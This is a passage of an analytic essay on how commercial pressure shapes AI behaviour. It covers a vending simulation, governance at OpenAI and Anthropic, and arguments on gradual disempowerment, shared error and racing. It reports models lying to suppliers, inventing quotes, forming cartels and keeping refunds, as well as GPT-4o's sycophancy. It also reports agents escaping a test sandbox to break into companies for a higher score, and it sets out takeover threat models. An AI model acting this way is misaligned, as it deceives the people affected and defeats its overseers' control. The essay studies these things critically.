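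As in the experiment with sponsored flights, the instruction can't explain why models given the same task behaved so differently. Opus 5 joined cartels in every game, GPT-5.5 joined none, and GPT-6 Astra earned the most money without lying. The differences must come from the models themselves, including the dispositions they acquired in training. Andon Labs suspects that models misbehave when their training environments reward misbehaviour. This would fit the experiments in which models trained on simulated sales or persuasion invented more claims, but the vending simulation doesn't test it because it involves no training.

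The wording of the instructions also matters, as the pricing experiments show, so a careful business could reduce the risk by stating which methods it forbids. But it would have to think of those methods in advance. A model with more reliable values would need fewer prohibitions, and would protect suppliers and customers even when the owner was careless or didn't mind some lying.

Refusing one kind of misconduct doesn't seem to stop a model from committing another. Opus 5.5 refused to join any cartel but kept inventing quotes. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depended on how easily someone could detect the misconduct rather than how much harm it would do. If so, the model would be least trustworthy where customers and regulators find its conduct hardest to check.

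Developers can change this conduct within months, as the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 shows, although the two played against different opponents. Businesses may not be willing to pay for the improvement, however. GPT-6 Astra never lied, while the cheaper GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. A simulated year cost $810 in fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. After those fees, Astra finished only about $400 ahead, which is well within the uncertainty of the results. A business that looked only at the balance would therefore have no clear reason to choose the honest agent.

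## Ownership, investors and written rules for model behaviour

A shop owner may have no reason to pay extra for an honest agent, but the company that trains the agent decides how honest to make it. That company's owners may want decisions that raise profits. Corporate law, special voting shares and written rules for the models all limit the owners' influence to some degree.

### What directors may and must weigh

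Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. They don't have to maximise profit every quarter. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely second-guess an informed decision that directors make in good faith and without a personal stake. A board could therefore refuse to sell a flattering chatbot if it believed honesty would keep customers longer.

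The board would have a weaker legal case if it admitted that honesty would always cost shareholders money. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, had adopted to protect its public-spirited culture. He held that directors of a for-profit company can't openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders.

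OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which gives their directors more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. That benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) found that the first version of the company's charter, from 2021, referred instead to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement".

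A duty to balance profit against public benefit doesn't specify how much profit directors should give up for how much benefit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, 2026), experts said that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come if the public benefit becomes costly.

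Enforcement is also weak, so the corporate form allows a board to put users ahead of profit but seldom forces it to. Under Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A wealthy campaigner could qualify at Anthropic, where $2 million would buy about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price of about $97. But the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no sensible person would approve it. A user misled by a chatbot can't sue under this duty, though other laws may help.

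### OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body meant to protect the company's mission. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it removed the caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, let the restructuring proceed in return for written commitments. Anthropic, which never had a nonprofit parent, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

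| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body meant to protect the mission | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Power over the board | Appoints and can remove every director | Elects and can remove four of seven directors |
| Its financial stake | About 26% at the restructuring | None |
| What directors weigh on safety questions | Only the mission | The mission, shareholders and others affected |
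| Outside enforcement | Two attorneys general, through the 2025 commitments | Mainly shareholders |

OpenAI's arrangement has stronger formal safeguards. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and directors may not consider shareholders' returns when deciding on safety and security. But flattery or a biased product recommendation may not count as a safety question, in which case the ordinary balancing duty applies. The foundation also depends on the company's value for much of the money it plans to give away. At the restructuring, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would in effect be supervising themselves.

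Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but they also have less power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and would have to work through the directors they elect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy and day-to-day management. They also don't approve changes to how Claude behaves.

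Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Selling more ordinary shares to the public doesn't dilute this voting power. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days in a row, the share disappears after a 450-day transition (International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*).

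In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees' votes on such matters are almost proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity, which should give more say to people who care less about getting rich. But their charities would still receive more if the share price rose.

The trust's independence is hard to judge because, as of early October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of the four board seats that the trust fills had been empty since May, and the chief executive could break ties on the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister,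 on the committee that nominates directors.

### Anthropic's listing and the pressure of spending

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest offering on record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed 17% above the offer price (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

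People who bought those shares have almost no say over Claude. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that they must trust the founders to do the right thing. This lack of a vote is the arrangement's main attraction for anyone worried about investors' influence on the model. Anthropic also warns investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if near-term shareholder value suffers. The document uses the capitalised term "Company Purpose" 42 times, by the Los Angeles Times' count, but Anthropic adds that it can't promise to achieve that purpose.

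Anthropic's spending commitments also put pressure on it. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $68 billion before any other costs, slightly less than the commitments due in the next year. The founders can outvote every public shareholder, but the company will still owe its suppliers this money. Some of those suppliers, including Google and Amazon, are also large investors.

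Anthropic could still afford to be quite cautious. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering brought in roughly $79 billion more. Third-quarter revenue was about $5.4 billion higher than in the second quarter. If holding back a model had wiped out all of that growth, the lost revenue would have equalled about 4% of the September total. Anthropic could survive a delay of a quarter or two, but several years without growth would make the commitments very hard to meet.

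The founders and staff also have money at stake. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and they can't sell their shares for up to a year. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day, so the people who train Claude can now see its commercial success affect their savings from day to day.

OpenAI is still private, and Altman told Fortune in September that the company wouldn't rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December, the expected listing had moved to the first half of 2027. OpenAI had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). The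 foundation can appoint every director, but a company that needs new money every year has to please investors whether or not they can vote.

### Rules written for the models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both documents address commercial motives directly. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in its own right. The assistant may serve only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec, so a shop that builds on the model can still tell it to sell the shop's goods.

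Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is, so that people return to it because it improves their lives and not out of compulsion. Under the constitution, Claude may consider legal, financial or reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight in its advice. For example, if Claude would help a journalist with a critical article about another company, it should give the same help with one about Anthropic.

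Anthropic is also unusually frank in the constitution about its own position, writing that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would develop AI with "less commercial pressure". It says that commercial success is useful to its mission, but that it must be willing to give that success up when the mission requires it, despite strong incentives not to.

These rules govern the model's goals, whereas most of the distortion described so far came from what the company measured. GPT-4o became sycophantic without having any goal of raising OpenAI's revenue. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released the April 2025 update, but the company didn't test for sycophancy, so the rule didn't stop the release.

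A model can also break a rule that was in its training material. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to hold very high standards of honesty, which it considers close to absolute. Yet in a simulation by Andon Labs, an instruction to make money was enough to lead several later Claude models to invent price quotes from rival suppliers to get lower prices.

### Who checks compliance

Companies mostly check their own models. They test them before release and publish selected results in documents called system cards. Outsiders can do some of this checking by comparing a model's answers with the published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned more than 100 statements from developers' rules into test questions and used the developers' own models as judges. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20% across 16 models from six developers. A developer's own model is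 a sensible judge of whether the company is consistent, but it may share the blind spots of the model being tested.

Such tests work best for visible behaviour, such as whether an answer flatters the user. They can't show whether a company chose the model because it earned more. To find that out, someone would need the results of the company's A/B tests and the record of how it weighed them. Anthropic has agreed to embed independent evaluators in the company, which could in principle give them this access. That would help with commercial influence only if the evaluators' job included checking for it as well as for dangerous capabilities.

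### Two costly decisions

Safety promises are most informative when keeping them would hurt a company's business. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

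The best defence of the change is that the public might be no safer if Anthropic stopped alone, because less careful companies that carried on would take its customers and set the industry's standards. This is a serious argument, and a board devoted only to humanity's benefit could accept it. But it excuses Anthropic from pausing when a pause would cost it most, and every competitor can make the same argument.

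Anthropic made this decision nine months before its shares were listed, so public shareholders can't have forced it. It was already a public benefit corporation, and the trust already had its power to elect directors. The episode suggests that competition can weaken a safety promise even when a company has strong limits on its owners' voting power.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The promise sounds unconditional, which is hard to reconcile with the February change and with the prospectus, from which thezvi concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A court would probably treat the prospectus as a more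 careful statement of the company's plans than a celebratory message.

In September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up some revenue and left Anthropic's newest model with less competition at a time when OpenAI was trying to raise money. This is good evidence that a commercial company can hold back a product it has already paid to develop.

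The decision is much weaker evidence that the foundation's control works. A manager who cared only about profit might have made the same choice, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, and a serious accident could bring lawsuits. It would be stronger evidence if the foundation's safety committee had forced the decision on unwilling managers. The danger was also conspicuous, and a model that merely flattered its users would be easier to release, as OpenAI showed in 2025 when it restored the milder but still sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

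### An owner's opinions

Owners may want things other than money. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's own posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. The developer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. He found no instruction in the system prompt to consult Musk and guessed that the model had inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that his views mattered. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the prompt.

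If Willison and xAI are right, nobody ordered the behaviour and nobody stood to profit from it. It could have cost xAI money, because a business customer is unlikely to want its assistant to look up Musk's opinions. One way to separate the two kinds of influence is to imagine that the company is sold. A new owner who wanted to make money would probably keep a feature that increased usage, such as the jealousy written into the companion Ani, but would have no use for Musk's opinions on foreign policy.

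Anthropic's special share shields Claude from investors by giving the founders more power, so it would not stop the founders from imposing their own views. It does spread that power among seven people, and if a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Published rules and outside tests are better protections against an owner's opinions. Users ran one such test for free when they examined Grok's searches.

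### Whether trustworthy models pay

Amodei argues that commercial incentives also reward good behaviour. He told Fortune that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). If he is right, much of the work a company does for its customers also serves its mission.

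Business customers now bring in most of OpenAI's revenue, up from about 30% earlier, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (2026). Brockman, the company's president, said that winning these customers takes confidence in the technology and a reputation as a dependable partner. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Customers of that size can demand tests that an individual subscriber could not.

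However, a business mainly needs a model to be honest with the business itself, and a shop may still want one that oversells to its customers. Anthropic also has an incentive to please individuals. In its filing, it calls individual Claude users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because they go on to recommend Claude at work. If flattery makes these users more enthusiastic about Claude, it could also help sell the business version.

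There is little direct evidence that customers reward honesty. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter after a period when, according to thezvi, its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality, not after a loss of trust. That is one commentator's interpretation, but it fits the vending results, where GPT-6 Astra's honesty brought no clear financial advantage over the cheaper GPT-6 Sol after fees.

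Legal liability should give companies another reason to be trustworthy, and it has already had some effect. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors after families sued. Liability works best when the harm is large enough to sue over and someone can prove what caused it. People will probably never sue over smaller harms, such as a chatbot talking them out of apologising to a friend.

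At the other extreme, a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be so large that it couldn't get insurance for them. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If $p$ is the chance of a disaster, $H$ the harm it would do and $W$ the value of the company, a risky release that would bring in a profit $G$ looks attractive to shareholders when

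$$G > pW$$

but it is worthwhile for society, counting only the profit as a benefit, when

$$G > pH$$

Suppose the company is worth $1.5 trillion, and the disaster would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening. The expected loss is $15 billion for shareholders and $100 billion for society. A release that earned $40 billion would make sense for shareholders but be a bad deal for everyone else.

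Reputation has a similar weakness, because customers can punish a company only for what they find out about. Users could see the absurd praise of April 2025 and post it online, but in the book-buying experiment only about one person in seven noticed anything when the chatbot hid its persuasion.

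## From commercial pressure to societal breakdown and catastrophe

Most of the harms in the cases so far fell on individuals, such as a user who became more confident in a mistaken belief. Some researchers worry that the same pressures could also lead to societal breakdown, in which institutions such as markets, courts and elections stop working, or to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future.

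Commercial pressure could lead to outcomes like these through a gradual loss of control, damage to a society's shared knowledge, or a race between developers. The argument for each begins with behaviour already observed and ends with a prediction.

### Losing control through proxies

*What failure looks like*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), gives an early version of the argument about control. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it makes persuading Bob much easier but does less to help him decide.

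Christiano expects this gap to widen wherever institutions rely on measurements. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. People could repair such proxies for a while, but eventually the systems would become too complicated to repair without more AI, which would itself pursue something easy to measure.

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, explains why companies would go along with this. In his story, firms buy software that automates management, and those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms begin to trade mostly with each other, forming a "production web". They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that consumers have been harmed. But the software pursues whatever its training happened to favour,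 and the firms eventually use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate fast enough to keep up. Each version ends the same way because firms still compete to produce more.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add an account of why institutions serve people in the first place. Combined, the three texts give this argument:

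1. Institutions pursue measurable proxies, and AI makes them much better at it.
2. Competition leads firms and states to hand work and decisions over to AI.
3. The economy, culture and the state serve people largely because they depend on people.
4. As that dependence disappears, they serve people less, and failures in one make the others worse.
5. People don't reverse the change while they still can.
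6. Humanity therefore permanently loses its influence over its future, and perhaps the means to survive.

None of this requires an AI that plots to take power. Every firm and government could simply be responding to its own incentives.

### How institutions could stop depending on people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it because the customer has money, and most customers have money because somebody pays for their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while people still do the tasks that AI can't, then collapse before AI has taken over the last of them. Good wages during the transition would therefore not mean that workers' incomes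 are secure.

In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is rich. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and unmet needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come from managing AI's place in society and supporting people's incomes, because no single faulty system causes the harm.

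Culture used to depend on human minds to carry beliefs and customs, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit goes away if AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas on their own. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the case shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

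Companies can also influence culture more directly by selling an unlimited supply of affection and patience, which are otherwise scarce. A companion chatbot that is always available can replace a friend without being better than one.

States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI companies to today's "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. Even a dictator depends on police officers, who might refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that check and could let a government stop protests before they grew.

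Repairing one of these systems may weaken another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains power over them just when it no longer needs their taxes. If the state instead polices AI's influence on culture, it gains more control over what citizens hear.

The claim about proxies has by far the best support. In the cases of Facebook's metric for meaningful interactions, Meta's hearts and the GPT-4o update, a measure stopped tracking what it was meant to represent. There is also some evidence that companies hand work to AI when it is good enough. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But code is unusually easy to check, and the real shops run by AI agents have mostly lost money.

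The claim that institutions serve people because they need them rests on historical evidence that is suggestive at best. Rentier states are often unresponsive, yet they still employ people and face revolts. Workers' share of income has also stayed steady through the arrival of tractors, factories and computers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the thinking to people, whereas AI may take over the thinking as well. That is a prediction about future AI, and so are the conclusions that follow from it.

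### Whether people would fight back

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people won't reverse the change in time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but almost none that makes them better. People notice what is happening to their society and argue about it. His example is a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank is failing can make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may strike, vote or riot long before it does.

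This is a good objection, but not an entirely reassuring one. Jedlička thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social rupture, so resistance might prevent a slow loss of control but lead to a breakdown instead.

Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people can resist because employers and governments depend on them, and that AI removes this dependence. A strike hurts an employer who needs workers, and a protest works partly because soldiers may side with the crowd. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks most would aim at the wrong targets. He also thinks countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

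A small model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $L$ be the share of their influence that people have lost. Suppose that lost influence leads to further losses at a rate $a$, and that people repair losses at a rate $b$, which shrinks as they lose the power to repair anything. The change each year is then

$$\Delta L = aL - b(1-L)L$$

The two effects balance when $L = 1 - a/b$. With invented rates of 10% for $a$ and 15% for $b$, that happens when people have lost a third of their influence. Society recovers from a smaller loss, but a larger one compounds.

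If something like this is right, a society could recover from every small loss but not from a large one, so past recoveries would be weaker evidence than they seem. But nobody has measured either rate, or shown that a society's ability to repair itself shrinks as its losses grow. If people resisted harder as they lost more, there might be no threshold.

Customers can correct a market by abandoning companies that harm them, but only if they have money to spend, and according to the argument, most people will lose theirs. Regulation faces a similar problem in Critch's story, where countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and grow quickly until stricter countries give in. Kulveit and colleagues likewise treat limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more profit it costs them. Neither text shows that stricter countries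 always lose, and rich countries have kept costly labour and environmental laws for decades despite competition from countries without them.

Another objection is that AI systems loyal to their owners would solve much of the problem. A firm whose software served its shareholders' interests could be just as automated as its rivals and have no reason to destroy the air its shareholders breathe. Critch's ending therefore seems to require a lot of disloyal software as well as competition. Loyal assistants might even help people coordinate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and bargaining.

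Loyalty to owners wouldn't protect everyone, however. Firms that each serve their owners could still do collective harm, as fishing boats that each serve their captain can together empty a lake. The firms would also owe little loyalty to people who own no shares, just as the agents in the vending experiments owed none to the simulated customers whose refunds they kept. The objection is a reason to think extinction is less likely, but it is a weaker reason to doubt a future in which a few owners keep their influence and everybody else loses it.

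Christiano also describes how the slow decline could end abruptly. A system that sought influence for its own sake would do well in training, because good performance earns a system more responsibility. If many such systems ended up running important services, a war or a cyberattack could set off a chain of failures from which people couldn't recover. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Experiments in which narrow rewards led to wider misconduct make the idea a little more credible, but the models in them cheated and deceived without showing a lasting aim of gaining power.

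A commenter on his essay added that the loss would become permanent if people also lost control of armies. As long as people control the weapons, they can in principle shut down the companies, though doing so would cause terrible harm if their food and medicine depend on those companies.

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 view that there is a 50% chance of humanity gradually ceding control in a way that leads to extinction, with the last people dying in the 2040s. The quoted passage includes no calculation, and it is hard to see what data could justify such a precise date.

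### Losing the ability to notice mistakes

In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, many moderate harms weaken a society until a shock brings it down. These harms include threats to epistemic security, which is a society's ability to produce reliable information, share it and act on it. According to Jedlička's summary, the others are manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological attacks, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Accumulative risk ends in collapse, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave a prosperous economy in which people no longer matter.

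Commercial distortion could contribute to such a collapse as follows:

1. Commercial pressure leads assistants to give pleasing or profitable answers at the expense of accurate ones.
2. Most people come to rely on a few assistants.
3. People then make the same mistakes, or stop challenging each other's, and fewer mistakes come to light.
4. A society that misses its mistakes handles other threats badly, and the damage accumulates.
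5. A shock that the society could once have survived causes a lasting collapse.

Shared mistakes are dangerous because independent ones tend to cancel out. Suppose $n$ people estimate how high a river will rise, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). The average of their estimates is then only as reliable as the average of

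$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. If a million people's errors have a correlation of just 0.1, their average is no better than that of about ten independent people. Asking another million would hardly help.

The Gradient Institute describes how AI agents built on similar models can fail together. Each one confidently reaches the same wrong conclusion, and to a human supervisor the failure can look exactly like agreement. The same could happen if staff at a newspaper, a ministry and a university all checked a claim with one assistant. However, the institute was writing about software agents, and people can also check a claim with colleagues, against their own memories or by direct observation.

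Flattery does a different kind of damage because it gives people different answers. A model might tell each of two neighbours in a dispute that they are right. Neither hears the other's point of view, so their separate mistakes last longer. Paid influence and an owner's opinions are more likely to push everyone in the same direction, as when Grok consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering political questions.

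The best objection to predictions of societal breakdown is that the measured effects of chatbots on beliefs are small. In the experiments on flattery, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and people who used a flattering chatbot for three weeks became no more certain of their views than people who used a neutral one. Effects like these are far from leaving a society unable to tell what is happening to it.

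Defenders of the argument can reply that those experiments changed the assistant for some people but nothing else around them. A participant who picks up a false belief may be corrected by a friend, but that check is weaker if the friend uses the same assistant. Trials that vary the assistant only for individuals would miss this effect, much as the experiments on social media feeds would have missed changes in what publishers wrote. Even the reassuring result is ambiguous, since people's views might converge because they heard good arguments from both sides or because they all heard the same arguments.

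This reply explains how a large effect could go undetected, but it gives no evidence that one exists. The step from small individual effects to many people missing the same problems is therefore the least supported part of the argument. Commercial pressure on answers is much better documented, and so is heavy reliance on a few assistants, with ChatGPT used by more than one billion people a week.

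Assistants could also make a society better at catching mistakes, as the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories suggest. An assistant that checked a politician's figures for anyone who asked would be more help than most citizens have ever had. The technology allows this, but companies may not sell it, because people in several experiments liked the more critical versions less. Christiano's distinction between persuading people and helping them find the truth also applies to well-meant persuasion.

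Market pressure helps more here than in the argument about control, because business customers who can check answers pay for accuracy, and the same underlying models often serve the public. This pressure encourages accuracy on facts that somebody has a reason to check. It has less effect on answers about political judgements or quarrels between friends, where being wrong brings no financial penalty. Regulators could require independent tests of how assistants answer contested questions, but the tests would need a neutral standard, which is hard to agree on.

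It is also doubtful that damage to public knowledge would be irreversible, since societies have recovered from long periods of propaganda and censorship. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies slowly develop cultural "antibodies", such as familiarity with spam and online radicalisation, but fear that AI will produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them. Users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update almost at once, but complained much less about the milder flattery that remained in the product.

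### Racing to build dangerous systems

The third argument has unusual support from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", warning that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

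The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree among themselves. OpenAI backed the effort as a company, saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September. He wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can worsen the risks of AI, and that developers must start slowing the growth of their models' capabilities. The two texts support an argument along these lines:

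1. A company gains customers, staff and investment by releasing a more capable model before its rivals.
2. Testing and precautions take time, so a company that takes more care than its rivals loses ground.
3. Companies therefore take less care than they would choose if they could all slow down together.
4. Some future systems will be able to cause a catastrophe if they go wrong.
5. Neither an agreement nor a law slows everyone in time.
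6. Somebody therefore releases, or loses control of, a system that causes a catastrophe which more care would have prevented.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard model of such a race, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a model for longer or release it early. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are invented.

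| | B tests longer | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests longer | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 1, B earns 4 |
| A releases early | A earns 4, B earns 1 | A earns 2, B earns 2 |

A earns one billion more by releasing early, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both release early and earn 2 billion each, although each would have earned 3 billion if both had waited.

The result depends on the payoffs. If an early release cost a company an average of 1.5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, A would earn 2.5 billion by releasing early when B waited and 0.5 billion when B didn't. In both cases, A would earn more by testing longer. This is the argument for market correction. As with liability, the argument is weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

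### How strong the evidence for a race is

Companies compete in this way, and competition has sometimes weakened their precautions. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. But companies have also slowed down on their own, as OpenAI did when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals carried on.

AI agents have also already behaved dangerously. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Altman told an interviewer that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The incident also supports the argument about control, because the agents were pursuing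 a proxy, the test score.

The incident was contained, but Amodei warned that within six to 12 months misaligned agents could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Damage on that scale would be a historic disaster but would not by itself end civilisation, so the claim that future systems could do so remains an extrapolation.

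Statements by AI executives also warrant some caution. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei's essay appeared. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the blogger Alberto lists "marketing ploy" among the readings of the essay, though he chooses to take it at face value. A shared slowdown could benefit Anthropic and OpenAI by preserving their lead. Blaming competition also gives a company an excuse for what it was going to do anyway. But many of the employees who signed in July presumably own shares or options that a slowdown could make less valuable.

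### Whether slowing down would help

The argument's conclusion says that more care would have prevented the catastrophe, and this is where I would expect a sceptic to press hardest.

Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on making models reliable and understanding what happens inside them could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would help little if current methods already work or if the problems will take decades to solve. Nobody knows whether either is the case, though the July breach is evidence that current methods are not good enough.

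Some people reply that competition can improve safety. Critch acknowledges that industries have raced to the top as well as to the bottom. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says rivals then become much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the tactic but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to go faster. He also considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. If he is right, copying them would not be enough to make the systems that the race produces safe.

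Regulation could change the profits in the table for everyone at once, but political institutions move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws seem to agree. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to pace development together and said this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

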